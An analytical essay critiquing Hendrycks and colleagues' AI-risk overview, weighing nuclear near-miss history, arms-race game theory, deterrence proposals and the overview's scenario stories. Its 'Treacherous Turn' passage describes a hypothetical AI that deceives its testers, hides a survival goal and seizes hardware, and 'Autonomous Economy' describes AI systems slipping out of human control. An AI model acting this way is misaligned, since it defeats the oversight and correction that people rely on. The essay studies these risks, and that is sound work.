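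Economists have found better evidence in industries that keep complete records. In 1990 Nancy Rose published a study of 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents afterwards, especially if they were smaller. An earlier study by Devra Golbe had found no clear link between profits and safety. Rose's result fits the explanation of Bhopal as cost-cutting by a business in trouble, but it is only indirect evidence about competition, since an airline's profits depend on more than the strength of its rivals.

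Changes in the law are a more direct test of how competition affects safety. The United States stopped controlling airline routes and fares in 1978, which sharply increased competition with little immediate change in the aircraft. Accident rates continued to fall, although many people had expected safety to suffer. Aircraft and air traffic control were also improving, so the rates might have fallen even faster without the change in the law.

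Catherine Hausman (2014) addressed this problem in a study of American nuclear reactors. Around 2000, many regulated utilities sold their reactors to companies that had to compete to sell electricity, while other utilities kept theirs. Hausman could compare changes in safety at the two groups over the same period, which removes the effect of industry-wide improvements. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that were sold, and it improved on some measures. One likely reason is that owners earn nothing from a reactor while it is shut down, so the new owners had a strong motive to prevent the faults that cause shutdowns.

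These studies are evidence against a general rule that competition makes dangerous industries more dangerous. They don't show that competition is harmless, because airlines and reactors had strict regulators throughout and Hausman measured minor incidents, not meltdowns. The effect of competition seems to depend on whether unsafe behaviour costs a company money soon enough to matter. An airline loses passengers soon after a crash, but Boeing's rushed work on the MAX helped it win thousands of orders before the first crash, and the costs of more than $20 billion came later.

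Hendrycks and colleagues also argue, without relying on any of the historical cases, that developers who follow careful safety procedures will be slower and will lose business to those who don't. This is most plausible where customers can't tell a safe system from an unsafe one, where much of the harm falls on other people, and where the harm appears long after the sale. All three could be true of AI, which would make it more like the Boeing 737 MAX before its first crash than like an ordinary airline.

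Researchers could test part of this argument without waiting for a disaster. They could record how long each AI company tested each model before release, and which planned tests it skipped or shortened. They could then compare releases that came soon after a rival's with the same company's other releases.

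## The nuclear arms race and the Cold War near misses

Hendrycks and colleagues compare rivalry over AI between states to the nuclear arms race. They argue that each superpower had reasons to take part in that race, but that it left everyone in more danger. Much of their evidence comes from two incidents, in each of which, by their account, a single Soviet officer prevented a nuclear war.

### The security dilemma

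During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other's weapons as a threat to its survival. Each built more weapons to protect itself, which gave the other a reason to do the same. Political scientists call this a security dilemma. It can happen even if neither side wants a war, because neither can be sure what the other's weapons are for.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect an AI race to work the same way, with every country improving its weapons and none gaining much advantage. They quote Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, who wrote that deterrence is a strategy for reducing "attacks, not accidents". More weapons could therefore deter deliberate attacks while making an accidental war more likely.

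Many strategists believe that nuclear weapons prevented a war between the superpowers. If they are right, the arms race made deliberate war less likely but accidental war more likely. Whether it made both countries safer overall depends on how close they came to an accidental war, so it is important to describe the near misses accurately.

### The 10 percent and the 99 percent

In their 2023 overview, Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of military leaders who can either build a system that brings a 10 percent chance of human extinction or refrain and face a 99 percent chance of losing a war. They write that rational leaders may choose to build it.

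Whether they should depends on how much worse they think extinction is than defeat. Let E be the badness of extinction and D the badness of defeat. If building removes all risk of defeat, it pays when

0.10 × E < 0.99 × D

which means that extinction must be less than 9.9 times as bad as defeat.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose a leader judges outcomes only by the number of deaths. If she counts only her own citizens, she should build only if defeat would kill more than about 10 percent of them. If she counts everyone equally, she should almost never build. The world has about 24 times as many people as the United States, so an American president who counted everyone equally would refrain even if defeat would kill every American. The gamble makes more sense to a leader who cares little about foreigners, or who expects to be killed after losing.

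The result also changes if defeat is less certain or if building does less to prevent it. In general, building is the better choice when E ÷ D is smaller than the reduction in the chance of defeat divided by the added chance of extinction.

| Chance of defeat without the system | Chance of defeat with it | Added chance of extinction | Building pays if extinction is less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0% | 10% | 9.9 times as bad as defeat |
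| 99% | 50% | 10% | 4.9 times as bad |
| 50% | 0% | 10% | 5 times as bad |
| 10% | 0% | 10% | Equally bad, so it never pays |

The example leaves out the risk from the rival's system. If the rival is building one with the same 10 percent risk, refraining no longer eliminates the risk of extinction. If the two systems fail independently, the chance that at least one causes extinction is 1 − 0.9², or 19 percent, so a leader who builds adds 9 percentage points to the risk. If she refrains, she loses the war in 99 percent of the cases where humanity survives the rival's system, which is 89.1 percent of all cases. Building is the better choice when 0.09 × E < 0.891 × D. The threshold is still 9.9, so her decision is the same as before, even though the risk to humanity is almost twice as high.

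If both systems have the same flaw and would fail together, her system adds no risk of extinction, and she should always build it. Real AI systems probably fall somewhere in between, since rival developers use similar methods.

However, two builders can't both be certain of winning. Suppose that each side has a 50 percent chance of losing when both build or both refrain, that a side that builds alone never loses, and that extinction is three times as bad as defeat. The table shows one side's expected loss, counting defeat as 1.

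| | Rival refrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Refrain | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| Build | 0.30 | 0.98 |

Each side is better off building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both refrained. This prisoner's dilemma is what Hendrycks and colleagues mean when they write that individually rational decisions can be collectively catastrophic. The dilemma disappears if leaders think extinction is more than about 5.4 times as bad as defeat, because refraining is then better whatever the rival does.

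So the race in this example depends on leaders who either don't mind extinction very much or don't believe the risk is as high as 10 percent. The second seems more common. A leader who puts the risk at 1 percent will accept it far more readily, and the most optimistic government could start a race that the others feel they have to join.

The 10 percent is also not fixed. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has long rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a set probability of disaster. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. A safer system is clearly better if somebody is going to build it anyway, but it can also tempt people who would otherwise have refrained. For example, two leaders who think extinction is 20 times as bad as defeat would both refrain if each system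 carried a 10 percent risk of extinction. At 2 percent, both would build, and the total risk would rise from zero to about 4 percent.

### Arkhipov and submarine B-59

In the introduction to the overview, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a Soviet submarine near Cuba on 27 October 1962, at the height of the missile crisis. American warships were dropping small depth charges to force it to the surface. They write that the captain and the political officer had both consented to launch a nuclear torpedo, which "would have launched" on any other submarine in Cuban waters that day. But Vasili Arkhipov, "the commander of the entire flotilla", happened to be on board and persuaded the captain not to fire.

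The submarine was B-59, one of four that had left northern Russia on 1 October, each with one nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov was the brigade's chief of staff, not its commander, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington. Svetlana Savranskaya, a researcher there, has collected testimony from the crews. It is much less clear whether anyone consented to a launch, because the witnesses disagree even about where the captain was at the time.

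Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, gave the best-known account, available in English as the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*. In his version, the submarine was still underwater, its batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C and men were fainting. After about four hours of explosions, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper, shouted that the war might already have started and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo. Savitsky then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface. Orlov doesn't say that Maslennikov or anyone else agreed to a launch.

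Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, told Savranskaya in 2012 that the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. In his account, American aircraft were flying low over it with searchlights and firing their guns. Savitsky thought he was under attack and ordered an urgent dive and the preparation of the nuclear torpedo. He couldn't get below quickly because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order to prepare the torpedo never reached the officer in charge of it. Ketov wasn't on B-59, and Orlov wasn't on the conning tower, where this exchange would have taken place.

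Arkhipov was on the tower, but in his only known public account, a 1997 talk published as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he mentioned neither an order to prepare a nuclear weapon nor his own part in stopping one. He said that the searchlights had blinded the captain, who for a moment could not give orders, and that by the time the captain could see again, it was clear that the plane was firing past the submarine. He added that a captain might instinctively have ordered a dive after the first shots, and would then have had no chance to work out whether the attack was real. Arkhipov was angry that a newspaper had revealed the story, so his silence about the order is not strong evidence that it was never given.

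*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reports that the other submarine commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given such an order. It also describes an incident on another submarine, B-130, that contradicts the claim about "any other submarine". Its captain, Nikolai Shumkov, ordered his crew to prepare the torpedoes, including the nuclear one, to impress the political officer. The officer in charge of the weapon told him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters. Shumkov later said that he had never meant to fire it, because the explosion would have destroyed his own submarine.

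The version in the overview is still repeated. In The National Interest's *Did You Know?* (2020), Maslennikov agrees to the order and only Arkhipov objects. This makes a better story because one man prevents a nuclear war. The evidence supports the weaker claim that an exhausted captain probably ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo and that Arkhipov helped to change his mind.

According to the National Security Archive (2012), the Soviet submarine captains had oral instructions to use the nuclear torpedoes if an American attack broke open the hull. The US State Department had told the Soviet Foreign Ministry that the small explosive charges were harmless signals to surface, but the submarine commanders said the message never reached them. The Americans did not know that the submarines had nuclear weapons. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concluded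 that unreliable communications and failing equipment might have led captains to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Orlov worried less about a deliberate launch than about an accident involving tired men and broken equipment.

### Petrov's false alarm

Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker near Moscow shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 when its computers reported incoming American missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) point out in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that it was a tense time, with the United States about to deploy new missiles in Europe and NATO preparing a military exercise.

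Hendrycks and colleagues write that Soviet protocol required a nuclear counterstrike, which was "the likely outcome" if Petrov had passed the warning on. Instead, he judged the warning false and "ignored it". The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives a similar account, in which Petrov waited for more evidence although the rules required him to alert his superiors.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist in Russian nuclear forces, disputes most of this. The computer sent the alarm to Petrov's superiors automatically, so he did not keep it from them. He telephoned them to say it was false. At least three levels of command were above his, ending with the General Staff, and Podvig is confident that one of them would have recognised the mistake.

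Podvig's more important point is that the Soviet military had organised its forces to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards. The story assumes instead that the Soviet Union planned to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack, as the United States could. In the 1980s the Soviet military was developing a way to launch while an attack was still under way, but even then it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. After a convincing alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary command, which made retaliation possible without ordering it.

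If Podvig is right, the claim that reporting the alarm would probably have led to a counterstrike is wrong. His argument is mainly about procedures, though, and frightened leaders might not have followed them. A preliminary command could also have been dangerous if American intelligence had noticed Soviet forces preparing to fire. Podvig accepts that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, but he thinks Petrov deserves great credit because Petrov didn't know either.

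Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a false alarm could have started a nuclear war if an AI had been in control. This is true if the AI could launch missiles in response to a warning alone. But the danger would come from the authority to launch before anyone had confirmed the attack, and a human with the same authority and ten minutes to decide would be dangerous too. In 1983 a computer had already assessed the satellite data and raised the alarm, but several layers of people and a policy of waiting stood between that alarm and a launch. The overview recommends that a human always make the decision to launch, which addresses only part of the danger, because a country could keep a human in charge and still adopt a policy that leaves no time to check the warning.

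### Luck and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues write that luck, more than wisdom, has saved humanity from nuclear war. Luck certainly helped on B-59 if Ketov's account is accurate, because a blocked stairway may have prevented a war. But Arkhipov's presence was less of a coincidence than it seems, since Orlov recalled that officers from the brigade's headquarters travelled on the other submarines too. On B-130, the rule about permission from headquarters worked as intended. Burr and Blanton credit "cool heads, professionalism, and some amount of luck" with keeping the crisis under control, which fits the evidence better than luck alone.

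As with the close calls that Sagan found, whether these incidents should make people more worried depends on what they expected beforehand. Learning about B-59 should make someone more worried if they thought no captain would ever consider using a nuclear torpedo, but it might reassure someone who already assumed that such incidents were common, because this one ended safely.

The absence of a nuclear war is also weaker evidence of reliable safeguards than one might hope. Suppose the Cold War included ten incidents as serious as these, each with the same chance p of leading to nuclear war. The chance of avoiding war in all ten is (1 − p)^10.

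| Chance of war in each incident | Chance of no war after ten |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 1% | 90% |

None of the Cold War near misses led to nuclear war, which is strong evidence that they did not each have a 50 percent chance of doing so. But this record would not be very surprising if each incident had carried a 10 percent risk, which most people would consider intolerable. The survivors of a nuclear war might also have written no history of it, so everyone who studies the record lives in a world where things went fairly well.

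People can learn from a near miss how each safeguard performed. On B-59, the American signalling procedure failed completely and radio contact with Moscow failed, but the presence of a second senior officer seems to have worked. These details are more useful to someone designing controls for a military AI system than an argument about whether Arkhipov saved the world. The Soviet submariners kept the incident secret for more than thirty years, so hardly anyone else could learn from it during the Cold War.

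### What scholars take from nuclear history

Many other writers on AI use nuclear precedents. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear weapons, nuclear power or the Cold War, and sorted them into four problem areas.

**Early development.** Some works examine the years around the first atomic bomb, when scientists and governments were deciding how to control a technology they barely understood. Katja Grace studied the physicist Leo Szilard's efforts to persuade colleagues to keep fission research secret, and found that he had limited success at best. Toby Ord showed how Soviet spies took information from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. He concluded that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its main ideas, so it couldn't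 count on a long lead for safety work.

Other works on security and strategy are about competition between states. Stafford and colleagues combined models of an arms race with models of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase the overall risk by encouraging people to deploy immature systems sooner, and that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. Most scholars in this group reserve the phrase "arms race" for military uses of AI, because AI as a whole is a general technology and not a weapon.

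The International Atomic Energy Agency is a popular model for international agreements on AI, but most of the studies that discuss it emphasise its limits. Inspectors can count fuel rods more easily than they can monitor software. Mauricio Baker was more hopeful, arguing that verifying an AI treaty could become about as manageable as verifying nuclear treaties if governments focused on computer chips and prepared the methods in advance.

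The newest and most optimistic group of analogies draws on domestic regulation of nuclear power plants, including incident reporting, insurance and requiring developers to demonstrate safety before they proceed.

Hatz concludes that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It gives researchers terms such as deterrence and stability, along with cautionary examples of policies that failed. It also makes radical proposals easier to discuss, since governments once seriously considered handing all dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. Researchers also learn something useful when they find that a policy that worked for uranium could not work for software.

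This is a good reply to people who reject the analogy merely because AI isn't a bomb. But Hatz included only works that engaged with a nuclear case in enough depth and used it to make recommendations about AI, so the review would mostly have missed researchers who thought nuclear history irrelevant. It can show what people use the analogy for, but not whether studying something else would have led them to better recommendations. Hatz also reports that several of the scholars acknowledge a more basic limit, which is that the nuclear age happened only once.

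### How AI differs from nuclear weapons

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, whereas private companies build most advanced AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) report that companies worldwide produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two. An AI treaty between governments would therefore have to bind companies too.

This also affects the 99 percent figure in the overview's example, because a company that loses a race loses money rather than a war. Hardly anyone thinks bankruptcy is a tenth as bad as extinction, so a chief executive who accepted the 10 percent figure couldn't justify building the system for profit alone. The usual justification is that someone worse would build one instead, which is an argument about the rival's system.

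Civilian and military uses of AI are also harder to separate than those of nuclear technology. Power stations don't need bomb-grade uranium, which gives inspectors a fairly clear line to check. AI has no such line, because a system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist design poisons. This makes the security dilemma worse, because a government can't easily tell whether a rival's new data centre is a threat.

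Because software is easy to copy, people anywhere can download a publicly released AI model and cheaply remove its safeguards, while moving a reactor or plutonium across a border takes effort and attracts attention. Klyman and Piliero accept that chips are a partial exception, since developers need many advanced chips and few countries can supply them. Chip controls can slow a model's development, but they do little once the model has spread.

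The clearest difference for the arms race argument is that a nuclear weapon in storage mainly threatens the enemy, while the system in the overview's example threatens the country that builds it. This is encouraging in one respect, because it gives governments a selfish reason for restraint that they lacked with nuclear weapons. But it also leaves no obvious equivalent of deterrence, since the threat of retaliation can stop a government from attacking but can't stop a system that nobody controls. Klyman and Piliero nevertheless list mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked, among the similarities between AI and nuclear weapons.

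### Deterring a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country tried to dominate the others by building a superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with physical attacks on data centres. Data centres are hard to defend, so every country would know that a bid for dominance would probably fail. The strategy also included keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and making the United States more competitive.

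The threat of sabotage could change the prisoner's dilemma described earlier. In that dilemma, a side that builds alone does well because it wins the war. If it expected rivals to wreck its project first, it would have much less reason to build. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also argued that states are already in this position.

The main objection is that MAIM works quite differently from nuclear deterrence. Under MAIM, a country attacks first because of what it thinks a rival is about to achieve, whereas under mutual assured destruction it retaliates after an unmistakable attack. In a 2025 commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubted that the parallel held. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that governments would struggle to observe what they needed to. Satellites can photograph data centres, but a better training method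 might leave no visible trace.

A government could therefore miss a real project or attack a harmless one, and the second mistake could start a war. Petrov's superiors could have waited for explosions before retaliating, and Podvig considers this option the most important safeguard. MAIM would remove it, because a government that feared a rival's superintelligence might believe that waiting for proof would be fatal. Bombing a data centre also wouldn't destroy copies of the model stored elsewhere.

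These objections are strongest against sudden attacks based on secret intelligence. They would matter less if governments agreed in advance on what counted as a dangerous project and allowed inspections. But governments that could agree on this might not need to threaten each other with sabotage.

### Whether talk of a race helps to cause one

Talk of a race can make a security dilemma more likely, because the dilemma depends on what each side believes about the other. In 2018 Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that the language of an AI race could be harmful even if no race existed, because it encourages countries to cut corners and treat each other as enemies. *Today's AI Threat*, from Stanford's security research centre CISAC, similarly argues that equating AI with a nuclear attack risks reviving the all-or-nothing thinking behind some of the worst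 dangers of the arms race.

In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The Soviets had only a handful ready by 1961, but the supposed "missile gap" helped win support for a large American build-up, which left the Soviet Union behind and gave its leaders reason to worry.

The magazine Current Affairs has criticised Amodei for describing how dangerous military AI could be, then arguing that democracies must build it to "match and outclass" autocracies. A Chinese official could use the same argument to justify building more of it.

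The reply is that a race already under way won't end just because people stop mentioning it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that AI might soon automate AI research and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing that research. One of them, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate. Common knowledge means everyone knows something and knows that everyone else knows it. Without it, a company that privately wants to slow down may keep racing because it assumes its rivals don't want to.

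Schulman's argument works best when each side would prefer to refrain as long as the other does. Learning that the other side feels the same way could then be enough to stop the race. That knowledge helps less in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side would still gain by cheating. Stopping such a race requires a way to check what others are doing and a penalty for breaking the agreement.

Other calls for restraint came before and after the statement. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that Anthropic had proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown in June. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* treats such a pause or slowdown as an arms control problem. Anthropic itself says that several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have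 to stop under the same conditions, and that each would have to verify that the others had stopped.

The July statement was more modest. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown and were not asking for one immediately. Amodei did ask for one in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check whether it kept its safety promises. He also proposed common limits for companies in democratic countries, followed by an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. His second essay, in November, concerned legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists its five principles, which include independent testing and a speed limit on AI that improves itself. *Anthropic CEO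 reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Amodei also disclosed a delay in training at Anthropic.

These calls are evidence against the strongest form of the objection, since people who talk constantly about a race have also proposed ways to slow it. They don't show that the proposals will work. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September essay, but adds that Anthropic was winning the race at the time. A company in the lead has an interest in rules that keep everyone in their current positions, even if its fears are sincere.

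In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials. One of the studies in Hatz's review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected it because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI". This may reassure American politicians, but it gives China little reason to take part. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) reports that China has called the idea a "Cold War tactic".

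The same study in Hatz's review compares the Baruch Plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The superpowers supported the treaty once each could destroy the other and both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from anyone else. An AI agreement could have a similar basis if both governments came to believe that an uncontrolled system would threaten them equally, whoever built it.

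## The five short stories and other invented scenarios

Hendrycks and colleagues also turned their argument about arms races into a story, "Automated Warfare", in which rival armies automate their defences and a false alarm then starts a war. Like the other four stories in the 2023 overview, it has no names or dates, and the authors don't give a probability for it or any of its steps. A reader can still ask whether each step would lead to the next, and which step most needs support from the rest of the paper.

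### Bioterrorism

In one invented scenario, a biotechnology company builds an AI model for designing treatments and shares it with approved researchers. Within weeks, someone leaks it online. An extremist group that has been trying for years to make a deadly virus uses the model to get the expertise it lacked. The group releases a virus, and millions of people die.

The story depends mostly on the model supplying knowledge the group lacks, which has to include practical laboratory work as well as design. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. They write that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to this number, and that AI assistants could multiply it many times over. Proportionality is a strong assumption, because it implies that newcomers would be exactly as likely to attack as existing experts.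 They could be less likely to if most are merely curious, or more likely to because they wouldn't have spent years among colleagues who might notice something wrong.

Researchers have disagreed about how much language models help. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) cites a review that found no good evidence that public models significantly increase risk, and a study that found recent models could give a motivated person significant guidance.

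### Automated Warfare

In one story, armies ask AI systems for advice and rely on it more as it proves better than their officers'. Then a new weapon shortens the warning before an attack, and commanders let the systems retaliate without human approval. The commanders know this is dangerous and would prefer every country to automate less, but they don't trust their rivals to hold back. One day a system wrongly detects an attack and retaliates. The other side's systems respond, and the war ends before anyone works out how it began.

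Crucially, both sides remove people from the decision to retaliate. If only one side did so, the other could stop after the first strike and ask what had happened. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that people will be too slow to keep up with automated weapons. As evidence that governments are willing to automate retaliation, they cite MonsterMind, which the US National Security Agency was developing, according to a 2014 leak. It would have blocked cyberattacks automatically, and a later version might have struck back automatically too.

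However, blocking a cyberattack is a much smaller decision than launching missiles. If Podvig is right that the Soviet military planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating, then at least one government responded to short warning times by making sure it could wait and still retaliate.

### Autonomous Economy

In one invented scenario, people let AI systems draft their emails, and then companies hand whole departments over to them because their rivals have done so. Companies copy the systems that do best, including charming ones that users don't want to lose. Soon the systems deal mainly with one another, too fast for people to follow. People forget how to run things, and some campaign for AI rights. When the systems begin to cause harm, nobody can take back control.

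This ending requires competition to produce selfish AI systems faster than people can remove them. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on the biologist Richard Lewontin, who wrote that natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, pass on their characteristics and spread at different rates. AI systems probably meet all three conditions, but the conditions don't determine which characteristics will become common. Dogs also meet them, and breeders have mostly made dogs friendlier.

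The overview also uses "selfish" broadly, for any trait that expands the influence of AI systems at people's expense. A system that takes over someone's job counts, even if it has no concept of humans. Competition favours such systems, but the ending depends on a much stronger kind of selfishness, in which systems protect themselves and disregard human welfare. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that competition favours this kind too, because a system willing to break the law when it won't get caught has more options than a law-abiding one. The size of that advantage depends on how often such systems get caught, which the companies and governments using them can influence.

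### Weak Safety Culture

A company's chief risk officer warns that its latest model is worryingly good at hacking, but the other executives overrule the officer and train a stronger one. After its release, police arrest an inexperienced hacker who used the new model to get further into a bank's network than anyone before. The company fixes that particular weakness. When the risk officer objects to the next model, the chief executive replies that last time "it turned out to be fine". The officer resigns, but has signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Terrorists then use the next model to steal nuclear and biological secrets from a government.

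The middle of this story has excellent historical support. The chief executive treats a near miss as proof of safety, as NASA did when it came to accept damaged O-rings. But a company could behave this way for years without causing a catastrophe, so the theft matters most, and the paper has less evidence for it. Its chapter on the AI race describes a 2015 cyberattack in which a Russian military unit cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine. The attack shows what expert, government-backed hackers can do, but not that a model could bring terrorists up to the same level. The story also stops at the theft, so the terrorists would still have to build and use a weapon.

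The company in the story already has a chief risk officer, as the overview recommends, but it hired the officer only to comply with regulation. The position makes no difference because the other executives can overrule the officer.

### Treacherous Turn

A company trains an AI system on long planning tasks in simulated worlds, and the system comes to understand that it is an AI in training. Whenever it behaves badly in a test, the company trains it further. It learns to pass the tests but keeps its own goal of surviving. After its release it is helpful, because people would shut down an unhelpful system. As people come to trust it, they supervise it less. Once switching it off would be extremely disruptive, it secures some of its hardware and starts to pursue aims that harm people.

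The whole scenario depends on training that changes the system's behaviour without changing its goals. Besides the Volkswagen comparison, Hendrycks and colleagues cite research on Trojans, which are harmful behaviours that stay hidden in a neural network until something triggers them. Researchers usually plant Trojans on purpose, so their experiments show that ordinary tests can miss a hidden behaviour, but not that training produces one by accident.

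For the survival goal, the overview borrows an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee if it is off. The robot values survival only as a means to an end, whereas the AI in the story values it as an end in itself. Hendrycks and colleagues connect the two through what they call intrinsification, in which a means gradually becomes an end, as when people who wanted money for what it could buy start to want money itself. They describe this part of the paper as the most speculative. But the story barely depends on this idea, because a system that valued survival only as a means to some other unwanted goal could deceive the company in the same way.

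### What a story can add

Setting out the steps in order makes it easier to see where someone could intervene. The company in "Treacherous Turn" tests only how its system behaves, so a reliable way of looking inside it might have exposed the hidden goal. In "Automated Warfare", commanders on every side want less automation, so an agreement they could verify, made years before the malfunction, might have prevented the war.

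The steps also reveal assumptions that a general argument can hide. "Autonomous Economy" includes no government, although governments have often regulated technologies that were changing people's jobs. In "Bioterrorism", the virus spreads for months before anyone detects it, so the story partly depends on poor disease monitoring, which the overview recommends improving.

The extremists in "Bioterrorism" get everything they need to know from a model, while the terrorists in "Weak Safety Culture" use a model to steal biological secrets from a government. Both could happen, but they would require different defences. Restricting what models know about biology would help against the extremists but do little to stop the theft.

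If a story's steps fit together, this shows only that no step rules out the next, which is weaker than an existence proof.

### Six likely steps

The main danger of a story is that people may find it more probable than it is. The conjunction rule says that two events together can't be more probable than either of them alone. To get the probability of a whole story, one multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Suppose a story has six steps, each 80 percent likely if the earlier ones have happened. The probability of the whole story is

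0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 26%

Every step in this story will probably follow from the one before, yet the story as a whole probably won't happen.

| Chance of each step, given the earlier ones | Six steps | Twelve steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 54% |
| 90% | 53% | 28% |
| 80% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 0.02% |

Each event's probability has to be estimated given the earlier events. Suppose the company in "Treacherous Turn" has a 50 percent chance of missing the hidden goal and a 50 percent chance of later relaxing its supervision. A careless company is likely to do both. If a company that misses the goal has a 90 percent chance of relaxing its supervision, the chance of both is 45 percent. Multiplying the two 50 percent figures would give only 25 percent.

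Critics can also make any story look improbable by dividing it into more steps. If a critic divides an 80 percent step into two equally likely ones, each should get about 89 percent so that the product stays the same. Giving each one 80 percent lowers the product to 64 percent, even though the story hasn't changed.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would suspend relations. An invasion and a suspension together can't be more probable than a suspension for any reason, but the average estimate was 0.47 percent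 for both events and 0.14 percent for a suspension.

Students made the same mistake about natural disasters. One group put the chance of a flood that drowned more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America at 2.2 percent. Another group put the chance of a California earthquake that caused such a flood at 3.1 percent.

Each person saw only one version of a question, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may have reminded forecasters of a realistic cause that the other group had overlooked, in which case 0.14 percent may have been the worse estimate. The two averages can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which is wrong. A story about AI could likewise correct the estimate of a reader who had never thought of a particular danger, or push it too high.

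People do contradict themselves in other experiments. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. About 65 percent of the students gave a higher answer to the second question. When the psychologists asked instead how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only 25 percent of students made the mistake. That share fell to 11 percent when they also asked how many of the men were over 55. Someone reading an AI story could do the same by imagining 100 companies in the position of the one in "Treacherous Turn" and asking how many would reach each step.

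This method may not always work. *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias, when it occurs* (Chandrashekar et al., 2021) repeated an earlier experiment, this time with 1,032 people, to test whether asking about numbers gets rid of the mistake. It used Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem, in which people read about Linda, an outspoken woman who cares about discrimination, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. The mistake persisted for Linda but did not appear at all for a second character, James. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, records the result as mixed. Both problems described people, so the result may not apply to stories about the future.

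Having something at stake improves people's judgements a little. *The effect of incentivization on the conjunction fallacy in judgments* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2023) combined studies with 3,276 participants and found that rewards for correct answers improved judgements by about 0.19 standard deviations. So a minister with good reasons to get the probability right could still get it wrong.

### Imagining an outcome

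Merely picturing a story's ending may also make it seem more likely to the reader. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought he was more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory. In a second experiment, students who imagined a good season for a college football team were more likely to predict that it would reach a major bowl game, but they were no more optimistic about its win-loss record. Asking students to explain the outcome as well as imagine it made no difference.

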